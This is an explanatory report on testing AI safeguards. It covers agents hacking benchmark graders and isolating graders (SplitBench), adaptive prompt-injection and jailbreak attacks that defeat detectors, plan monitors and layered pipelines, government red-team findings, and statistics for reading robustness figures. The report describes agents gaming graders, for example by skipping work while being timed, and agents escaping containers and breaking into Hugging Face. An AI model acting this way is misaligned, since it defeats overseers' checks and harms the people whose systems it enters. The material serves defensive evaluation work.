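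The earlier version of the loop supports the same conclusion. In it, Zhong and colleagues repaired graders without isolating them, and the success rate of guided attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks fell only from 50% to 39%.

Much of the benefit of repair also depended on being able to change the output list, which sets the files to be copied. When the list was fixed, the white-box attacker still succeeded 86.6% of the time, even though the loop could rewrite the tests repeatedly. A builder who isolates a grader but treats this list as a minor set-up detail would lose most of the protection.

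Removing the validation steps made the graders harder to attack, but honest success fell to 71.2%, with most of the drop coming within two rounds. A model that is pushed only to stop attacks when it repairs a grader will also make the grader reject unusual honest work. Of the three validation steps, replaying known solutions helped honest success the most, which fell to 87.6% without that step.

Dropping only the fresh solve left honest success almost unchanged, at 91.5%, but raised the white-box attack success rate to 73.2%. The reason isn't clear. A failed solve gives the repairing model useful information for its next attempt, which may lead to better repairs, but the difference may also be partly chance.

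### KernelBench and SETA

Zeng and colleagues applied the method to two other collections of tasks. KernelBench tasks involve writing kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, which are graded on correctness and speed. SETA's tasks cover many kinds of system administration. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5's attempts succeeded on 53 KernelBench tasks and 155 SETA tasks.

| Type of attempt | KernelBench: shared | Isolated | Repaired | SETA: shared | Isolated | Repaired |
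|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided attack | 67.9% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 39.1% | 15.9% |
| Unguided attack | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| Attack with the grader's code | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| Honest attempt | 98.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |

Isolation nearly eliminated attacks on KernelBench by agents that could not read the grader. For these tasks, it included moving the timer out of the process that runs the submitted program, because an agent could tamper with it there. The tasks also share one grading program, so a repair found on one can help with the rest, and Zeng and colleagues let the models exchange notes between tasks. No guided attacks succeeded, but the guidance came from the team's own preliminary runs of the loop, so this result is a poor test of unfamiliar attacks.

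SETA's graders differ from task to task, and many of their tests are shallow. If a test checks only that a report contains the expected entries, an invented report passes in any sandbox. Isolation therefore stopped fewer unguided attacks on SETA, leaving more for repair to stop. Honest success also fell more on SETA, from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by five points for Claude Opus 5.

The white-box attacker did better on repaired KernelBench tasks than on repaired SETA tasks, although KernelBench looked much safer in the other tests. One reason is that a KernelBench grader has to both run and measure the submitted program. In one task, the loop's attacker learned to do the work properly while the grader was checking answers and skip it while the grader was timing. After five repairs, the loop found no more attacks and classified the grader as robust. Claude Opus 5 then moved the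 calculation to the CPU, whose running time the grader did not measure.

### Limits of these tests

The model GPT-5.6-Sol was one of the three attackers and also decided which high-scoring attacks were cheats. If it mistook cheating for honest work, the reported attack success rate is too low. In the original audit, people checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed cheat and found no false accusations, but this check could not reveal cheats that a judge missed. No judge examined the honest attempts, so an agent that cheated when told to work honestly would have raised the honest success rate.

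The attackers also had only three attempts per task. With the grader's code, Claude Opus 5 still defeated 71.6% of the repaired Terminal-Bench graders at least once. Without the code, it had cheated on 295 tasks across the three collections before the repairs, and it failed all three attempts on 201 of those tasks afterward. More attempts would presumably succeed on some of the 201. The 102 Terminal-Bench tasks are also not a random sample, because the researchers chose tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could both solve and hack.

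The biggest gap is that nobody trained an agent against the repaired graders, even though training acts as an adaptive attacker with far more than three attempts. An agent in training usually can't read the grader's code, so the 12.1% for unguided attacks seems a reasonable first estimate. But the agent can learn a little about what the grader checks from every score, so over a long training run it may approach the white-box attacker's 63.1%. Zeng and colleagues suggest repairing graders during training but leave that experiment to future work.

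### Moving the verdict out of the sandbox

Zeng and colleagues' design still determines the test results in the sandbox where the agent's code runs. Houlamy and colleagues think this is why a white-box attacker still succeeds 63% of the time. Their own system, SplitBench, runs the agent's code in one place and judges the results in another.

In one SplitBench task, the agent must extend a small scripting language so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter, "ace". An ordinary test contains both the expression and the expected answer, and runs alongside the agent's code. SplitBench sends only the expression into the sandbox. A small program there runs it and returns the result, which a trusted component outside the sandbox, called the Oracle, compares with "ace". The agent's code could take over the whole sandbox and report that every test passed, but the report would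 have no effect because the Oracle checks the returned value. Each test, or group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, gets a fresh sandbox, so one cannot interfere with another.

This gives the grader something close to the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle, which neural verifiers lack. Everything except the hidden test data and a random seed can be public, and the benchmark's owner can replace the test data without redesigning the grader. For the two public benchmarks that Houlamy and colleagues used, though, the key is no longer secret, because anyone can look up the tests.

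Coding agents converted 180 of 202 tasks for SplitBench, at a median cost of about $10 each. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer software projects. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 ordinary attempts. Houlamy and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the grading code, but not the hidden answers, and had it attack every converted task once. Claude's own safeguards stopped 12 attempts. SplitBench rejected 126 of the remaining 168, so the attack success rate was 25%.

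That is much lower than 63.1%, but the two figures come from different tasks and different attackers. Zeng and colleagues chose tasks known to be hackable, and their attacker could read any answers in the test code. Part of the gap is a real benefit of the design, since a grader outside the sandbox can keep its answers secret. Nobody has tested both designs on the same tasks with the same attacker, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

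None of the 42 successful attacks used a flaw in SplitBench itself. Weak tests in the original benchmarks accounted for 33 of them. In one of these, the task was to count the tokens in a dataset, but the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so the attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. In three other cases, the agent's code took over the program that reports results and supplied acceptable values without implementing the feature. This worked because the Oracle can check a value but not how the code produced it.

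SplitBench also excludes tasks that end in a running service and tasks with a speed target. The agent's code controls the place where the grader would have to measure speed, so KernelBench would not fit. For 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench still accepts the test program's own report on whether old features work, because rewriting thousands of such tests would take too much effort. An agent could forge those reports, but it would still have to produce the right values for the new feature.

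*Multi-step SWE* (2026) uses an intermediate level of isolation that needs fewer resources for long programming projects. Its graders rebuild the program from the agent's source files and run it under a restricted user account that can neither read the expected answers nor write the score. They stop all the agent's processes before computing the score. For some tasks, they also change the inputs of published tests so that an agent that has memorised the published answers fails.

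All these designs depend on the agent staying inside its sandbox. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security evaluations used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape a container and take control of the host machine. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for material related to their tasks. SplitBench uses the same general kind of container, and Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that such an exploit would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets up. They suggest replacing the container with a lightweight virtual machine, which would provide stronger isolation and leave the rest of the design unchanged.

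## Testing the whole system against an attacker who knows its design

Zeng and colleagues' isolated graders stopped about four in five attacks by an agent that worked from published exploits, but almost none by an agent that could read the grading code. Because the result depends so much on the attacker, a builder who wants a reliable figure needs to test against one who knows the design and has time to adapt to it.

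The test should also cover the whole system. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, the classifier flagged one attack that still got through because of a bug in the code that was supposed to stop the response. A test of the classifier alone would have missed that bug.

### The procedure

Take an assistant that reads mail and keeps a calendar. A thorough test goes through these steps:

1. State what the attacker wants and what the attacker can reach. Here the goal might be to get private calendar details to an outsider, and the access might be sending mail and reading the replies. A program should be able to check the goal, for example by looking for those details in outgoing mail.
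2. Show the testers the design, including the verifier's instructions, its thresholds and the order of the checks. If the builder started from a published guard model, the testers should have its weights too.
3. Fix a budget in attempts, hours or money before starting, and record when each success came.
4. Run several kinds of automated search, and give the search the verdict and score from every component after each attempt.
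5. Pay skilled people to attack the same system.
6. Read the successful attacks by hand to confirm that they reached the goal.
7. Measure harmless use with the same models, versions and thresholds.

Testers who see the design and every score have an advantage over most real attackers. Giving them this access saves money, because testers who can see which check stopped an attack need fewer hours to find what a patient outsider would eventually find. The test results also remain valid if the design leaks.

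### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The best evidence that such a test changes the result comes from a study that Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and later presented at USENIX Security 2026. They tested twelve published defences against four kinds of attack. The gradient method uses the model's internal values to improve an attack step by step. The reinforcement learning method trains a language model to propose attacks, based on how well its earlier ones scored. The search method has a language model revise the most promising of its earlier attempts. For the fourth, over 500 people attacked the defences in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

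For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. They also gave the reinforcement learning attacker the part of each paper that explained how the defence worked.

Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates (ASR) near zero in their original evaluations, and most had rates above 90% under these attacks. Two only change the prompt, one by marking which text the model should trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Their ASR was as low as 1% on AgentDojo's static attacks, and the search method raised it above 95%. The ASR for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%.

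The defences closest to a verification layer are four stand-alone detectors, which read text going into or out of the model and block whatever looks like an attack. The table covers these four and a fifth defence, MELON, used to protect an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search method could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and the last column covers only the scenarios where it succeeded.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | ASR, static attack | ASR, search method | Median queries to first success |
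|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard held up best of the four detectors, but the agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks when using it. PromptGuard barely hindered either harmless work or attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that many successful injections look like ordinary office text when read out of context, so a detector could catch them only by also flagging many legitimate emails. They report that combining several detectors did not solve the problem, but they give no figures for this.

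Their results for a newer model, GPT-5 Mini, show how a static test can credit a defence with the model's own resistance. An agent using the model with no defence resisted every standard attack, so any detector placed in front of it would have scored an attack success rate of zero. But the search method succeeded against the same undefended agent in 75% of scenarios.

MELON checks for injected instructions by running the agent twice. The first run does the user's task. The second replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the tools' outputs. If the second run repeats a tool call from the first, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON flags the outputs as containing an injected instruction. The paper that introduced MELON calls it a provable defence, but it depends on an injection having the same effect in both runs.

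With an agent on Llama 3.3 70B, the search method beat MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model wasn't told how MELON worked, and in 95% when it had the paper and the implementation. In this rare measurement of how much secrecy helps, hiding the design lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, a real benefit but not enough to rely on.

### What people added

Contestants beat all 40 challenges in the contest. They could watch the agent reason and act, but the organisers did not tell them which defence, if any, they were facing.

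Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search method on 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. Much of that gap comes from the number of people. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search also had only one run per scenario, and the researchers think several independent runs would have helped it considerably. The contest therefore gives good reason to hire many testers with different habits, but weaker evidence that a typical expert beats a program.

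Another reason to supervise automated attackers is that they can raise their scores without exposing a weakness in the defence. In one experiment, the reinforcement learning attacker did this by repeating a phrase many times, a form of reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand. The automatic scoring in the contest also failed sometimes, and human judges had to settle appeals.

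### What the twelve results leave open

The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each came from its own benchmark and attack method, and the human contest covered only some of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, but their search on AgentDojo needed few queries. Every median they report for it is 110 or lower, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The attacker's main advantage was access to the detectors' confidence scores, which a product would normally hide.

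Three of the four detectors were classifiers far smaller than the language models Anthropic uses as verifiers. PromptGuard, for example, has 86 million parameters. The failure of these small classifiers is weak evidence about the large exchange classifier, which took paid testers 100 hours to defeat completely.

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested did not include designs that restrict an agent's authority. They left out CaMeL and similar systems because these fix their plan before reading any planted text, so the attack would have failed automatically in most of the chosen scenarios. The study therefore does not prove that nothing works against prompt injection. The researchers add that such designs suit a limited set of tasks, and that a fair test would use tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. Ma and colleagues later included tasks of that kind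 in their tests, and defences that restrict actions did fairly well in them, partly by leaving work undone.

### An attacker with the weights

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences against an attacker with white-box access to both the agent and the defence. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent and agents built on two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 50% of the time against all eight.

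For the defences that included a detector, the researchers searched for text that would both make the agent obey and avoid being flagged by the detector. Carlini and Wagner had beaten image detectors in the same way eight years before. One of the detectors, a small model trained to recognise injections, caught 61% of the original attacks. It caught 1% of the attacks this search produced against the Vicuna agent and 10% of those against the Llama agent.

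In the study, 9% of the original attacks succeeded against the Llama agent with no defence, and more than half of the adapted attacks succeeded with each defence in place. The 9% is a static result, because nobody had fitted those attacks to the agent. The undefended agent would surely do much worse against an attacker with its weights, so the higher rates do not mean that the defences weakened it. A fair baseline gives the same attacker the same budget against the system with the verifier switched off.

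Zhan and colleagues did not measure harmless use, so they say their figures can't show which defence is better. Their agents were also weak. The attacks assumed white-box access, which is more than an attacker has against most commercial products, but this is the right assumption for a company that takes its verifier from a public repository.

### More rounds, and a memory of them

An attacker who sees only a system's answers can still learn from them. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much this matters in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. In each of the benchmark's 21 scenarios, one language model tries to manipulate another that has a job to do, such as sorting support tickets without revealing a code. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the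 earlier ones.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in a total of 945 contests. After one round, the attack success rate was zero against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, it was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and still rising. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, up to 19.0%.) A single-round test would therefore have found almost nothing wrong with any of the three models. These contests had no separate verifier, but a single-round test of one would have the same problem.

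An attacker with more attempts is more likely to succeed by luck, so the researchers ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, but never succeeded when they had no memory of them. At least in those scenarios, learning accounted for the successes. This is also a reason to doubt tests like Thota and colleagues', in which the attacking model was never told whether its rewritten prompts had worked.

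Memory also helped the defender. In another control, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests against a defender with no memory of earlier rounds and in 17 of 54 against one that had it. Most verifiers judge each case by itself, so an attacker's earlier attempts don't affect the decision. Keeping a record of recent refusals for each account looks like an easy improvement, although nobody in these studies tried it on a separate verifier, and an attacker with several accounts could get around it.

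Opus and Gemini have opposite weaknesses, which the average rates hide. In a larger rerun, Opus gave away a protected password in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3 of 60. When an attacker forged a message from someone in authority, Gemini accepted it in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. A tester who chose only one of these goals would have picked the wrong model for a user who cared about the other. Adding a paragraph that told the defenders to trust their original instructions over later additions reduced successful attacks in two false-authority scenarios from 23 in 90 contests to none, but password leaks stayed at 18 in 45.

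Jain and colleagues also saved successful attacks and replayed them. The replays worked 67% of the time against the same model and 12% of the time against a different one. Since a third of the same-model replays failed without any repair, one failed replay after a verifier is repaired is poor evidence that the repair worked. The low success rate against a different model helps explain why attacks collected from other systems make such an easy test.

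The benchmark also has limits. The agents had no real tools, most pairings had only five contests per scenario, and attacking models sometimes refuse to attack, which a human tester wouldn't.

### A check on a robot's plan

The sharpest fall in performance under adaptive attack comes from robotics. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes a short plan in words before moving the arm. Because the plan is readable, they could check it against the user's instruction, giving most weight to whether both name the same object.

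The check's AUC is the probability that it ranks an attacked case as more suspicious than a clean one. A perfect check scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. When an attacker altered the plans without taking the check into account, the AUC was 0.996. When the attacker made the same alterations but also made the plans satisfy the check, the AUC fell to 0.493. A further refinement of the attack lowered it to 0.259, so the check usually rated attacked plans as less suspicious than genuine ones.

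In live runs, the check flagged 98.9% of the careless attacks, 5.5% of the careful ones, and 6.3% of clean runs. Both kinds of attack did the same damage to the robot's work. The attacker in this experiment could edit the plan directly, which is unusually strong access, but the check also did poorly against attackers who only altered the camera image and didn't try to evade the check. The plan and the movement were both based on the altered image, so they stayed consistent. PlanGuard avoids that problem by keeping outside content away from its planner.

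The same study illustrates why the test should include harmless use. Trinh and colleagues combined the plan check with a second check that looked for unusual movements. The combination at first appeared to raise the robot's success under attack by 24.6 percentage points over the plan check alone. But the plan check's threshold had been stopping 40–67% of clean runs, which made it easy to beat. When the researchers set both the combination and the plan check alone to stop about 8% of clean runs, the advantage disappeared. The robot succeeded in 42.2% of attacked runs with the combination, 48.8% with the plan check alone and 49.8% with no check. Because a stopped run counted as a failure, no check could have raised success above 49.8%.

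### Layered pipelines

Many companies put several checks in a row: one on the prompt, one in the model's training and one on the answer. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, found that an attack designed to defeat such layers one after another succeeded 71% of the time against a pipeline that had stopped every conventional attack.

They work with FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and their recommendations are more useful to a builder than the attack is:

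- Don't reveal which layer refused a request. Every refusal should have the same format and take the same time, because a quick refusal suggests that the first filter made it.
- Don't use a publicly available model as a filter, since attackers can practise on it.
- Test the pipeline with attacks designed to get through several layers.

The evidence for the first recommendation is fairly good. The attack that succeeded 71% of the time required knowing which layer had blocked an attempt. When McKenzie and colleagues prepared the attack on one system and used it on another that didn't reveal this, it succeeded 33% of the time. Withholding the information therefore helps but doesn't prevent the attack. Their pipeline was a research model built from open components, and they let it wrongly flag up to 15% of harmless requests, a rate no product could accept.

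Hiding which layer refused also means that honest users learn less about why they got no answer. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 when a classifier has handed their request to an older model. This is considerate, but attackers also learn from it exactly which part of the system to work on. A company may reasonably decide that candour matters more than secrecy, provided it has tested the system on the assumption that attackers know which layer refused.

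### What government testers found

Public contests and academic studies mostly attack research systems or older models. The UK government's AI Security Institute attacks the safeguards of leading commercial models with their developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they examined. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

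However, the effort needed to break two leading systems, released six months apart, differed greatly in the report's comparison, which used requests about biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a method that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times the effort. The UK AI Security Institute links such progress to additional safety training, faster repair of reported jailbreaks and extra monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers. This is probably the best outside evidence that separate verifiers have an effect in real products, but it comes from only two systems, and their developers changed several things at once.

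The protection is strongest against biological misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, reports that breaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A model's capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted. Davies concludes that improvements come from engineering effort. This is consistent with the stronger protection against biological misuse, since companies have put most of that effort into biology.

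Cybersecurity has since received more attention, with similar results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks that an agent carries out in several steps. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how Davies's team passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the flaws and report back. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

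OpenAI searched much harder for universal jailbreaks in its next model, GPT-5.6. The July 2026 system card reports over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search, along with attacks by outside experts. According to Penligent's account of the card, the institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to the launch. Some took only hours, though the testers had extensive grey-box access, meaning they knew some of the system's internals. In a short test of Claude Fable 5, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak but did not find one.

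FAR.AI's own tests of the released models give a very different impression. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-assembled ones on each of four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous domain, and found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses the institute found before these tests, which took place in mid-July. But Timm and colleagues also deliberately excluded any method that adjusts an attack after seeing the target's response, which is how the institute's testers work. They present their test as a minimum standard and warn that passing it does not show that a model is secure.

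In their test, expertise helped attackers against the two weaker models even without adaptation. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the experts' jailbreaks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The experts mostly exploited the same weak points that the random search had found, but far more efficiently.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

There is a good case for keeping a defence that can be broken if it makes attacks slow or expensive. An attack that takes an expert seven hours is a serious obstacle for a novice, who the institute expects would need far longer. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak with their tools costs about $58 for Grok 4.5, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost above $14,000 for the two strongest models, if one exists. Long attacks are also more noticeable,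 which gives the company time to find the account and close it. Even Nasr and colleagues think that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Making an attack more expensive to find deters attackers less when they can reuse it. If an attack costs $14,000 to find, an attacker who can use it only once needs to gain more than that, while one who can send the same injection to 1,000 users before the developer fixes the hole pays only $14 per user. Jain and colleagues' replays suggest that reuse is realistic against the same product and much less so against others. How quickly the developer fixes the hole therefore matters as much as the verifier's strength, and so does retesting, since an untested fix may leave the attack working.

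An attacker who wants help with a weapon can also take the request to whichever model is easiest to break, so one company's expensive safeguards protect the public only as far as other companies have them too. But an attacker who wants to get into a particular firm's mail assistant has to break that assistant, so the firm gets the full benefit of what it spends on safeguards.

A defense's strength has to be weighed against how much it hinders honest users. PIGuard stopped the search method in 29% of scenarios and made it use about three and a half times as many queries where it succeeded, but the agent completed barely half as much harmless work. Anthropic's probe and classifier would refuse about one request in 2,000, and its testers needed 30 hours to find one serious weakness. Anthropic's trade-off is plainly better, though neither system is unbreakable.

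The reply fails where an attacker loses nothing by trying, as with an agent in training, or needs to succeed only once. If an agent can empty a company's bank account, a thief will pay for 800 queries or a week of expert work. The builder of such an agent needs the gate to limit how much the agent can transfer, even when the verifier approves the wrong payment.

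## Reading a published robustness figure

Most people who choose a verifier never run an adaptive test on it. They rely on a figure from its developer or a research paper, and even an honestly reported figure can mean much less than it seems to. A few short calculations usually show how much a reader can conclude from it.

### A handful of successes

Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's older pair of classifiers had 2.2 times as many serious vulnerabilities per query as its exchange classifier (their counts give 2.1). Testers made hundreds of thousands of queries, but the uncertainty in this ratio depends almost entirely on the number of vulnerabilities they found, 13 for the older pair and 2 for the exchange classifier.

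If rare events happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. This distribution can be used to calculate a 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit reasonably well with the observed count, here 13. Testers would find 13 or more vulnerabilities only 2.5% of the time if the expected number were 6.9, and 13 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 22.2. The old pair received 695,000 queries, so dividing both expected numbers by 695 gives a range of 0.010 to 0.032 vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

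| System | Vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, so comparing two systems directly is better. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the 921,000 queries in the first two rows. If both systems were equally easy to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier, and it would have had two or fewer of them about 25% of the time. The old pair's true rate could be anywhere from half to 19 times the exchange classifier's.

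A small number of successful attacks is weak evidence that two success rates are the same. Anthropic reports that handing flagged requests from Claude Fable 5.1 to an older model does not make prompt injection easier. In its tests, one attack in 1,653 succeeded against the older model and four in 5,471 against the newer one. With only one success, the older model's true rate could be as high as 0.34%, almost five times the newer model's measured rate. Anthropic has better evidence from Fable 5, where more attacks succeeded and the two rates were 1.13% and 1.43%.

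Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat every query as an independent try. Testers sent about 114 queries an hour to Anthropic's final system (198,000 in 1,736 hours), so most queries were probably small changes to earlier ones. A tester stuck on a bad idea adds thousands of failures that give the same information. If testers learn from one another, one person's discovery also raises everybody else's chance of success. So the number of independent tries is probably closer to the number of distinct ideas than to the number of queries. A tester who automates the work can also lower the success rate per query by sending more queries that fail.

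### No successes at all

If an attack has a true success rate of *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no successes solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/6,000, or 0.05%, on the success rate. At that rate, an attacker who made 2,000 more attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison adds that the failures are no guarantee against "someone with a more sophisticated approach". The bound applies only to attacks like those tried, and more failures of the same kind would not limit the success rate of a stronger attack.

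The right value of *n* is not always obvious. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against its browser agent with the company's strongest safeguards on. The test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Counting attempts gives a bound of 3/1,290, or 0.23%. But attempts on the same scenario resemble each other, so counting scenarios is safer. That gives a bound of 3/129, which means as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be breakable within ten attempts.

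### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 independent attempts, 39% in 100, and 92% in 500 (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ = 0.918).

A defence that slightly lowers an attacker's chance of success per attempt therefore does little against a persistent one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model with and without protective instructions in its prompt. The instructions lowered the best attack's success rate from about 50% to 46% per attempt, but only from 99.8% to 99.5% over ten attempts. Each per-attempt rate comes from 24 samples, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

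Attempts in that test were close to independent, but in other tests they often are not. The next table compares the share of tasks that attackers broke with the share they would have broken if every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed. The last two rows come from *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against web-browsing agents, in which the attacker revised the attack after each failure. For those rows, the success rate is for the first, unrevised attempt.

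| Test | Attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks broken | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 33% (13 of 40) | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 7% (1 of 14) | 66% |
| Repaired Terminal-Bench graders, attacker with the code | 3 | 63.1% | 71.6% | 95% |
| Browsing agent on Claude Sonnet 5 | up to 64 | 2.05% | 31% | 73% |
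| Browsing agent on Kimi K2 | up to 64 | 0.59% | 95% | 32% |

The calculation predicts too many broken tasks when some tasks are much harder to attack than others. The two rows for Opus 5 have almost the same attack success rate per attempt, but in the computer test all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario. The calculation predicts too few broken tasks when the attacker learns, as happened with Kimi K2. The attacker could also learn with Sonnet 5, but most tasks apparently resisted every attempt.

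A defence can also look better on one measure than on the other. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the coding scenarios with and without probes that inspect what the agent's tools return. The probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded by 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%. The number of broken scenarios, which matters more when an attacker needs just one success, fell less sharply, from 23 to 15.

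Attack success rates for different products are comparable only if they allow the same number of attempts. On a benchmark of prompt injections that people had written for a competition, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic gives 2.0% for Opus 5 within the same number of attempts. Comparing the Opus 5 figure with Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1% would hide most of that tenfold difference.

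Robustness figures also have to come from the same version of the test to be comparable. Two months later, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 4.8% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts, up from 2.0%, after the benchmark had grown from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. On the 40 coding scenarios, the success rate per attempt rose from 0.56% to 2.68%. One possible reason is that the later test let Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack, answer some requests. Changing the model, its safeguards or the set of attacks can change a robustness figure severalfold.

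### When attacks are rare

Most traffic is harmless, so even a very low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 (an invented number) are attacks. If its verifier detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, it will raise 95 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
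- Wrong flags: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 95 / 5,095 ≈ 1.9%

Perfect detection would add only five correct flags, while halving the false positive rate would remove 2,500 wrong ones. Whether 5,000 wrong flags are acceptable depends on how the intervention component responds to a flag. If it refuses one answer, one user in 2,000 is mildly annoyed. If it closes the account, about 98% of the closed accounts belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

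The same verifier would look almost perfect on a typical test set. With 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless exchanges, it would correctly flag 950 attacks and probably wrongly flag at most one harmless exchange. Precision and the F1 score depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless exchanges, so a buyer can't carry them over from a balanced test set to real traffic. Accuracy is even less useful, because a verifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate in the illustration.

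A second check on the flagged cases can remove most of the wrong flags. If it again detects 95% of the attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless cases, about 90 correct flags and 50 wrong ones remain. But the harmless cases that reach it are those that look most like attacks, so its false positive rate on them will probably be higher than on ordinary traffic.

### Mistakes by the model that keeps score

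Few teams read every answer by hand, so a language model usually decides whether an attack succeeded. Let *t* be the true attack success rate (ASR), *r* the share of real successes that this scorer recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

reported ASR = r × t + f × (1 − t)

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used scorers with human labels. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its false positive rate was 5.8% on one set of responses and 3.9% on another. On the second set, the published scores imply that it recognised about 92% of real successes.

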